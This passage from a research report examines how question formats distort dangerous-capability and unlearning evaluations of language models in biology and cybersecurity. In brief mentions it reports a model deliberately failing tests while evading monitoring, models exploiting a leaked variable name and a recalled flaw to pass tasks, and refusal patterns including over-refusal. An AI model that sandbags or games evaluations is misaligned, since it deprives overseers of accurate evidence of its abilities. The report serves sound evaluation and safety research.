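Removing most of the refusals changed multiple-choice accuracy by no more than two points in any of the five models, so refusal training had evidently not affected their choices. The written accuracy in the last column is harder to explain. It should have risen if the models had been refusing questions they could answer, but it rose in only one model and fell in three.

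Grading errors are a likely reason. One of the smaller models refused 84% of the open requests, so it could have answered at most 16% correctly, but the grader gave it 18%. With 39 questions, each grading mistake changes the score by 2.6 percentage points. Bowen and colleagues trust the multiple-choice scores more, and we can't tell from their written scores how much the refusals concealed.

A model labelled "unrestricted" may still refuse requests, so the label can't replace a refusal rate. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests of Llama 3.1 as running "without guardrails", but Bowen and colleagues point out that the models tested still refused.

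### Chance scores after unlearning

Unlearning methods usually work with two collections of text, a forget set on the unwanted subject and a retain set on everything else. Training then minimises

forgetting loss + λ × retention loss

The forgetting loss falls as the model gets worse at the forget set, the retention loss rises if it gets worse at the retain set, and λ sets the weight of the retention loss.

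In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the results on WMDP in both multiple-choice and written-answer formats. For written answers, they used another model to judge whether each reply implied the reference answer. Before unlearning, 70% of the model's replies did.

Two of the methods gave similar scores on multiple choice. After NPO, which trains the model to give the forget set a lower probability than before, the model chose the right answer 28% of the time. After RMU, which pushes the model's activations towards a random direction when it reads forget-set text, it chose the right answer 27% of the time. When the models had to write the answer instead, the RMU model was still right 16% of the time and the NPO model 2%.

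NPO also damaged the model, although that result seems to make it the more thorough method. In one example, the NPO model answered an open question by repeating the same meaningless string. It scored 46% on MMLU, compared with 60% for the RMU model. Fan and colleagues found that NPO had pushed the model's scores for all four answer letters down to similarly low values, and that the highest-scoring tokens were gibberish.

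In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) give a simpler example of why chance accuracy is weak evidence of unlearning. A model trained to always answer A would score at chance without losing any knowledge. They regard lower multiple-choice accuracy as necessary for successful unlearning, but not sufficient.

The researchers therefore added a test based on written answers. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn the documents supplied with WMDP's cybersecurity questions into new questions with short reference answers. Gemini discarded documents with little useful content, wrote three to five questions about each of the others, and threw out any question that made no sense without its document. The researchers then measured the unlearned models' cross-entropy on the reference answers, without having the models write their own. Cross-entropy is the answer's average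 log probability per token with the sign reversed, so a higher value means a less probable answer.

With natural logarithms, a rise of 1.7 means that each token is about 5.5 times less probable on average. The table shows how three methods changed Gemma 2 9B, which initially answered 58% of the WMDP cybersecurity questions correctly. Gradient difference directly trains the model to make unwanted answers less likely and harmless ones more likely. LIRA, the researchers' own method, changes how the model represents the question.

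| Method | Multiple-choice accuracy, change in points | Cross-entropy, hazardous answers | Cross-entropy, harmless computing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | −1.1 | +35.5 | +1.9 |
| RMU | −24.0 | +1.7 | 0.0 |
| LIRA | −21.2 | +5.4 | 0.0 |

The methods rank in opposite orders on the two formats. After gradient difference, the model was almost unable to write the hazardous reference answers, but it still picked the right option 57% of the time, so it could still recognise the answers. RMU had the largest effect on the model's choices and the smallest on its ability to write the reference answers. A researcher who used only one of these tests could judge either method a success, depending on the test.

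Cross-entropy also has weaknesses. Like other full-text scores, it covers only one wording of the answer, and it rises if a model has only learned to begin with a refusal. These models had also trained on questions and answers of this kind, so the test was much closer to their training than multiple choice was.

### Forgetting one form of a question

An experiment with harmless facts shows how much that closeness matters. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) trained models to forget facts about 200 famous people, such as that Stephen King was born in 1947, and then measured how far the probability of the right answer had fallen in three formats.

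Training the model to refuse direct questions lowered that probability by 58% on direct questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions and about 5% on multiple choice. Gradient ascent, which trains the model against ordinary text about the person, lowered it by 49% on fill-in-the-blank questions and 20% on multiple choice. Ye and colleagues suggest that the training makes "1947" less probable after King's name but doesn't change the probability of the letter A, so the model can still choose 1947 when it is option A.

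Unlearning can fail to transfer even between similar kinds of question. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) wrote two sets of questions about the same findings in scientific papers, using multiple choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and questions about whether one statement explains another. They trained a model to forget the answers to one set and tested it on both. When they used the gradient difference method on computer science papers, OLMo-3-7B's score fell from 94% to 58% on the questions it was trained to forget, but only from 89% to 88% on the others.

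Forgetting did spread further in some tests. On medical papers, a version of NPO cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 72% to 27% on the questions used in training and from 56% to 15% on the others. The model's MMLU score also dropped, from 65% to 47%, so part of that forgetting was probably general damage.

### What score should unlearning aim for?

Chance is not necessarily the right target on WMDP. When Easley and Farquhar read 128 of the cybersecurity questions, they judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge at all. One asks which command changes a file's permissions. A model that had forgotten only the dangerous material would guess on 108 questions and still know many of the other 20. If it kept the original 58% accuracy on those, its total would be

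(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20)/128 ≈ 30%

If the model got all 20 right, its total score would be 37%. A score of 25% would mean it had also lost harmless knowledge, or could no longer answer properly.

*SHRED* (2026) searched the documents that researchers use as the forget set for long words from the right answers. It found at least one match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. A method that removed exactly what those documents contain should leave many cybersecurity answers intact, so a score at chance suggests that the method blocked something broader.

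Knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove has sometimes come back later. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that this recovery could depend on whether the tester scored the letters of the answer options or their full text.

### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

Filtering the training data avoids some of these problems because the model has nothing to suppress. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data with most texts about hazardous biology removed. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A weaker version rechecked flagged documents in the final stage and restored some of them.

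Before comparing the models, the researchers checked how easy WMDP's biology questions were to guess. Always choosing the longest option gave 46% accuracy. Three larger models that saw the options without the questions scored between 50% and 55%, and all three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.81%). If they had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on about 20. The researchers set those 405 questions aside, leaving 868 that were harder to guess.

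O'Brien and colleagues also scored the full text of each answer without showing the model the list of options, using the log probability averaged over the answer's length. They dropped 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "both A and C" as an option. Chance accuracy is 25% in every column below.

| Model | All 1,273 questions, % | 405 shortcut questions, % | 868 sturdier questions, % | 1,076 questions without visible options, % |
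|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | about 25 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | about 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for comparison | 72.4 | 89.1 | 64.6 | 46.3 |

In the first column, the filtered models score lower than the rule of picking the longest option, so a model could get their scores without knowing any biology. The scores therefore don't show that any of the knowledge survived filtering, even though the strongly filtered model scores more than half as high as the unfiltered one after correction for chance (20% against 37%).

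Restricting the test to the sturdier questions lowers every score, but the filtered models' corrected scores are still about half the unfiltered model's. One reason may be that the sturdier questions contain some clues, since a question stayed in if even one of the three guessing models got it wrong. The best of those models must have got about 33.5% of the 868 right without seeing the questions, which is close to what the filtered models scored with them.

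When the options are hidden, the filtered models drop to chance while the unfiltered one stays 11 points above it. This fits a different conclusion, that filtering kept out nearly all of this knowledge and the remaining multiple-choice score came from the options. The evidence is limited because this format is hard for every model. Llama 3.1 8B falls from 72% to 46%, even though nobody had filtered this subject out of its data for the experiment. A filtered model might also have some knowledge that is too weak to make the right wording the most probable.

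The filtered models might also have scored lower because they had less practice with multiple choice, if the filter had removed too many test-like documents. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one extra training on general multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points on the sturdier questions, so the gap between them remained. Filtering also had little effect on MMLU, where the weakly filtered model scored 44.7% and the unfiltered one 45.7%, a much smaller difference than the one between NPO and RMU.

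The format also affected which safeguard looked better. The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal signals. Circuit breaking led to slightly lower scores on multiple choice, while filtering did so when the options were not shown.

Filtered models can still use hazardous information they are given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote another 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstracts. When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, but the models with circuit breaking mostly failed to use it. A filtered model's low score without documents is therefore weak evidence of how it would do with a search engine.

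## Choosing a format for dangerous-capability tests

Developers test new models for dangerous capabilities to decide how much protection a release needs. OpenAI, for example, requires safeguards for models it rates "High" in biology and chemistry, meaning that they could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. A test can rule out a danger only if models that fail it really lack the ability, and it can confirm a danger only if models that pass it could give someone real help.

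A simple argument supports using multiple choice to rule out dangerous capabilities and open tasks to confirm them. Choosing an answer is usually easier than writing one, so a model that can't pick the right answers probably can't produce them. An open task has no options to help the model, so a model that completes one has probably relied on its own ability.

An invented example puts numbers on this. A tester thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability. Models with the ability pass a multiple-choice test 95% of the time, and models without it still pass 50% of the time, because they recognise facts or rule out options. On an open task, the pass rates are 60% and 5%. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model has the ability after it fails:

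P(able | fail) = P(fail | able) × P(able) / P(fail)

| Result | Chance that the model has the ability, % |
|---|---|
| Before any test | 30 |
| Fails multiple choice | 4 |
| Passes multiple choice | 45 |
| Fails the open task | 15 |
| Passes the open task | 84 |

Failing the multiple-choice test is the most reassuring result, and passing the open task is the most worrying. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) similarly argue that a poor score on real biology benchmarks is a good sign, while a good score is "highly ambiguous".

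The argument works only if models with the ability rarely fail the multiple-choice test and models without it rarely pass the open one. If refusals made models with the ability fail the multiple-choice test half the time, they would fail as often as models without it. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability would still be 30%.

### Failing a test despite having the ability

Refusals were a serious problem in OpenAI's recent biology tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, each with a raw score and a score that counts every refusal as a right answer. If refusals earn nothing in the raw score, the difference between the two is the share of questions refused, so we can also work out how the model did on the rest:

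score on answered questions = raw score / (1 − share refused)

| Test | Format | Raw score, % | Answered questions only, % | Refusals counted as right, % | Expert threshold, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Multiple-response | 55.8 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 31 |
| ProtocolQA | Short written answers | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.4 | 54 |
| Tacit knowledge | Single-select | 63.3 | 86.4 | 90.0 | 80 |
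| TroubleshootingBench | Short written answers | 48.4 | 57.0 | 63.5 | 36.4 |

The verdict changes only for the tacit knowledge test. Astra's raw score is well below the threshold, but it declined the equivalent of 16 of the 60 questions, at least in part. It would have needed to get 10 of those right to reach 80%, which seems likely given its score on the others. The test was multiple choice, so that format no longer reliably avoids refusals, although the older models that Bowen and colleagues tested almost never refused to choose an option.

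Another option is to test a version of the model trained not to refuse, as OpenAI does for its higher "Critical" level. But such a version can score lower for reasons other than refusal. On a test of predicting how small changes affect a human protein, the version trained not to refuse scored 0.35 and the ordinary model scored 0.40. OpenAI reports the higher of the two scores.

A model can also fail because it chooses badly. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, the model saw five candidate proteins, exactly one of which bound to a given target, but it wasn't told how many did. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and GPT-6 Astra 0%, far below the 30% threshold. If a correct answer must name the binding protein and no others, picking one candidate at random would score 20%. Scores so far below 20% suggest the models often picked several candidates or none. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how well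 the models could have ranked the five.

That test was one of three OpenAI used to decide whether its updated model had reached the Critical level, according to *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). The model scored below the threshold on that test and one other, and since two made a majority, OpenAI skipped the third. It retired both tests a month later, partly because some interim versions of Astra had seen a variable name containing "single_true" and inferred that only one protein in each set of five would bind. A leak like that would raise scores, so it can't explain the low ones. The protein test was weaker evidence for OpenAI's conclusion than the score suggested, but the conclusion may still have been right, because an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol had also scored below the threshold on the third test.

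A model can also look less capable than it is when the scoring program fails to recognize its choice, as happened in the Meta and Reflection AI tests described earlier. Or the model might fail on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring.

### Passing a test without being able to help

A model can pass a multiple-choice test by using shortcuts like those in WMDP's options. Open-ended tasks remove these shortcuts, but a model may still pass by remembering a solution. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark built from known security flaws. In one case, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI thinks exposure to past flaws may have inflated the score, so it built a second set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still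 did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set and found two flaws that nobody had reported. These results are much stronger evidence of a usable ability than the 100% score.

The grader can also be wrong. In the other protein and DNA test that OpenAI retired, language models designed DNA sequences, and a computer model scored them by predicting how strongly they would bind to certain proteins. A high score could mean that the designs would work in a laboratory, or just that they exploited mistakes in the predictions. OpenAI now prefers tests based on laboratory measurements.

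Even a correct written answer may be of little use to the person who receives it. Ho and Berg write that some people doubt chatbots add much to biological risk, because some laboratory skills come only from practice and the necessary equipment is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Neither multiple-choice nor written questions test for hands-on skill or access to equipment. Ho and Berg think these objections have some force but may overstate the importance of hands-on skill. They conclude that the evaluations of the time did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but could not rule it out. They therefore consider Anthropic largely justified in adding stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

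### One virology test in two formats

The choice of format can hide progress from one model to the next. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), in which models troubleshoot laboratory problems. The test comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. OpenAI used a single-select version in its report on o3, a reasoning model from 2025. SecureBio later tested o3 and its predecessor, o1, on the stricter multiple-response version it recommends.

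| Model | Single-select, % | Multiple-response, % |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 59 | 35 |
| o3 | 59 | 44 |

o3 looked no better than o1 on the single-select questions but was 9 points ahead on the multiple-response ones. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier single-select version may have reached their ceiling. A ceiling of 59% would be surprisingly low, though, and could mean that many of the questions had faulty answer keys or no clear best answer.

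Multiple-response scoring also magnifies small differences. If each question has five statements and a model judges each one correctly with independent probability a, its chance of getting the whole question right is a⁵. On that assumption, o1's 35% corresponds to judging 81% of the statements correctly, and o3's 44% to judging 85%. A gain of four points per statement, which a single-select test could easily miss, becomes nine points per question. The calculation is only a rough guide, because real statements are not independent and the number per question runs from four to ten. The format may not explain the whole difference, because the question set also changed slightly between the two tests and different organisations ran them.

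Strict scoring is useful for comparing models but can mislead when the aim is to rule out a danger. On the same assumption, a model that scores 25% would get 76% of the statements right. Its score would fall below OpenAI's expert threshold of 31%, but it could still have substantial knowledge of virology.

### Human baselines in the wrong format

Companies often compare a model with human experts to show what its score means. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro had no such comparison, so Reed and colleagues compared the model's results on the report's six chemistry and biology tests with published expert scores. The model beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. But Reed and colleagues warn that the virology experts took the harder multiple-response version of the test, while Gemini took the single-select version.

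Comparing models and experts on different question formats can exaggerate the models' lead. o1 and o3 both scored 59% on single-select questions, 37 points above the virologists' average of 22.1% on multiple-response questions. When the models also answer in the multiple-response format, o3's lead falls to 22 points and o1's to 13. Both models still outscore the virologists, but on a test where the real gap was smaller, a mismatch like this could reverse the result.

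A baseline can also be too low because the people taking the test didn't try hard enough. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen of what is now the UK AI Security Institute, reports that this can happen when people are paid a fixed rate per answer plus a bonus for each correct one. When a question looked too hard, some people wrote a short wrong answer and moved on. For large experiments, the institute now asks colleagues how they would exploit the payment scheme.

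Readers can spot such problems only if a report describes the test properly. Reed and colleagues judged reports on three leading models from spring 2025 against STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat a test addresses, its design and scoring, the elicitation, the model's results, the human or other baseline, and the conclusions. Several criteria concern format. Under STREAM, a report should state what kind of question a test uses and how it is scored, which safeguards were active, how the human version differed from the model's, and which results, if any, would rule a capability in or out.

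For each test, the table gives the number of criteria that a report met at least in part, out of those that applied.

| Report | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| o3, written version of ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| o3, long written biology questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4, best result on any test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best result on any test | 5 of 19 |

None of the reports included an example question, full details of elicitation, or the specific evidence that would overturn its conclusions. The companies published these reports before STREAM existed. McCaslin was the standard's lead author, so the scores come partly from people who wrote the standard. To limit bias, two analysts scored most tests independently, and the researchers invited each company to dispute the results.

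### Choosing software from a list of 53

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared the two formats on newer models. Seven models had to choose suitable software for biological tasks. They included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three models with public weights. Each model could search the web and answered every question three times.

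The test had 61 questions. In 32 of them, the model had to identify software for a general function, such as generating protein structures. The other 29 described a specific design goal that carried some risk. Each question came in two formats, one where the model picked from a list of 53 tool names and one where it had to name a tool without the list.

On the general questions, six of the seven models scored above 80% with the list of tools, and all seven did slightly worse without it. The models scored lower on the riskier questions in both formats, but again generally did better with the list. When one tool on the list is suitable, a blind guess would be right about 2% of the time, so luck probably explains little of the gap.

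The list may have helped more than the small gap suggests, because the open version accepted more answers. Without the list, a model could earn the mark by naming any suitable tool, including one that was not among the 53. With the list, it had to choose one of the 53, even if it would otherwise have named another tool. If, for example, recognising a name on the list added 10 points to the list score and the wider marking added 8 to the open score, the gap would be only 2 points. Web search may have narrowed the gap further by letting the models find candidate names.

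Refusals and content filters, which Lee and colleagues call denials, also lowered some scores. On the riskier questions, denials were common in both formats for models with private weights but rare for those with public weights. Denials cannot explain the whole drop in scores, since models that answered nearly everything also did worse on the riskier questions. But the riskier questions were separate questions rather than the general ones with more context added, so they may have been harder.

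In the second part of the study, the models had to operate two biological tools on their own, for tasks such as redesigning a harmless fluorescent protein. Most models that weren't blocked could do at least some of this work, but not reliably. On one of the tools, failures often resulted from a single misstep or a small calculation error. Lee and colleagues think a user who checked the model's work and asked questions could probably prevent many of them. Failing an agentic test, in which a model must carry out a task with software tools, is therefore stronger evidence that the model can't reliably do the task alone than that it can't help a person do it.

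### What developers and evaluators do

In mid-2025, automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, by Ho and Berg's count. The three most common were VCT, WMDP and parts of LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology research. By then, models had largely saturated the last two, scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to show much further progress. A saturated test also can't rule out danger, because every new model passes it.

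VCT has since become much less useful for this purpose too. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the questions it answered, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. It scored about the same on VCT-v2, a version designed to be harder to pass with shortcuts. If the two versions are otherwise equally difficult, shortcuts probably explain little of its score on the original.

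OpenAI turned 108 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA section into short-answer questions. Each describes a published laboratory procedure with an error added, gives the result of following it, and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the written version harder and more realistic. OpenAI gave it to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience, and used their 80th-percentile score, 54%, as the threshold. This avoids the mismatch that affected the virology baseline. Ho and Berg still doubt that the test is very realistic, because its errors are artificial and anyone following a published procedure could look up the correct version.

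GPT-6 Astra failed to reach that threshold even when refusals counted as right, but it comfortably beat the experts on TroubleshootingBench, another written test of the same kind of skill. Scientists based that test's 156 questions on procedures they had used themselves, many of which are not available online. One explanation for the opposite results is that the experts found this test much harder. Their 80th-percentile score was only 36.4%. A written test can therefore seem to rule a danger in or out depending on how well a small group of experts scored.

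OpenAI now thinks that TroubleshootingBench and the tacit knowledge test may be close to saturation, and is considering retiring both. The newest tests go beyond the formats discussed so far. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picks out three exploratory ones:

- Bio-Probe gives the model a hypothesis and details of an experiment, and asks for the probability that the results support the hypothesis. This is a kind of verification with a graded answer.
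- EUREKA-Bench asks the model to develop a new method for a prediction task in biology. Accuracy and novelty are marked separately.
- A simulated laboratory test measures how much of an experiment the model can carry out on its own, using harmless organisms.

Bio-Probe uses 21 results that the researchers had not shared publicly, so the model can't have memorised them. But with so few results, chance could affect the score a lot. If each forecast were marked right or wrong, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

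The UK AI Security Institute relies more on open questions than on multiple choice. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain that open questions are closer to how people use chatbots and that models can't answer them by ruling out options. Answers usually run to 100 to 400 words, and a language model marks them using guidance written by experts. For each new model, experts typically mark 50 answers per test as a check. Agreement between the automatic marks and the experts' is usually 0.75 to 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The institute records refusals separately and reports accuracy both for all questions and for those the model tried to answer. It combines these tests with longer tasks, trials with people, or both.

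SecureBio evaluates models using static question sets, agentic tasks, tests of whether they refuse hazardous requests, and conversations with its own virologists. Its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show why refusals should be measured separately. On one hazardous agentic task, an early version with the external biology filters off refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier models tested the same way had refused them all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request, even with the filters off.

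A refusal test also needs harmless questions, to catch a model that refuses everything. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of high-risk requests and answered 99% of safe ones.

### Cost, secrecy and purpose

Time limits what a tester can do before a release. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report two weeks after that. Once good questions have been written, a multiple-choice test can be run and scored cheaply in that time. Written answers need a calibrated grader, and agentic tasks take longer still. RAND allowed up to four hours for each attempt at operating a tool. Laboratory trials with people cost the most, and Ho and Berg suggest running them at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for every release.

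Even these trials may overstate the danger if the task is too simple or the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would have to obtain. They may also understate it, because participants have less time and motivation than a real attacker would.

Published test questions may end up in training data, and some would be hazardous to publish. RAND therefore released only the general wording of its prompts and a few examples of their structure. But outsiders can't judge a test they know almost nothing about. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one representative question, with hazardous details removed if necessary, and keeping the rest private. The marking guidance for written tests needs the same protection as the questions because it contains the answers.

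The table matches each purpose to a format on the basis of this evidence. The costs are relative.

| Purpose | Format | Main error | Check | Cost | Secrecy of test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out basic knowledge | Single-select multiple choice | An able model fails because it refuses, chooses badly or has its answer misread | Test a version that doesn't refuse, read the failed replies and try some questions in writing | Low | Keep the questions private, apart from one safe example |
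| Compare models or track progress | Multiple-response | Strict scoring hides partial knowledge, or the test saturates | Also score each statement, and give people the same format | Low, plus expert time for the baseline | Keep the questions private and replace them regularly |
| Show that a model can give useful advice | Written answers | The grader accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones | Have experts mark a sample from each new model | Medium | Protect the marking guidance too |
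| Show that a model can do the work itself | Agentic task | The model recalls a known solution, or one slip hides its ability | Use new tasks, repeat them and read the records of each attempt | High | Use unpublished data and keep solutions out of the model's reach |
| Show that a model helps people | Trial with and without the model | The task or conditions differ too much from real use | Use realistic but harmless tasks and allow enough time | Highest | Publish the design, but withhold hazardous details |
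| Test safeguards | Hazardous and harmless requests to the released version | A refusal passes for a lack of ability, or the model refuses too much | Report refusals separately and measure ability without safeguards | Low to medium | Keep the hazardous requests private |
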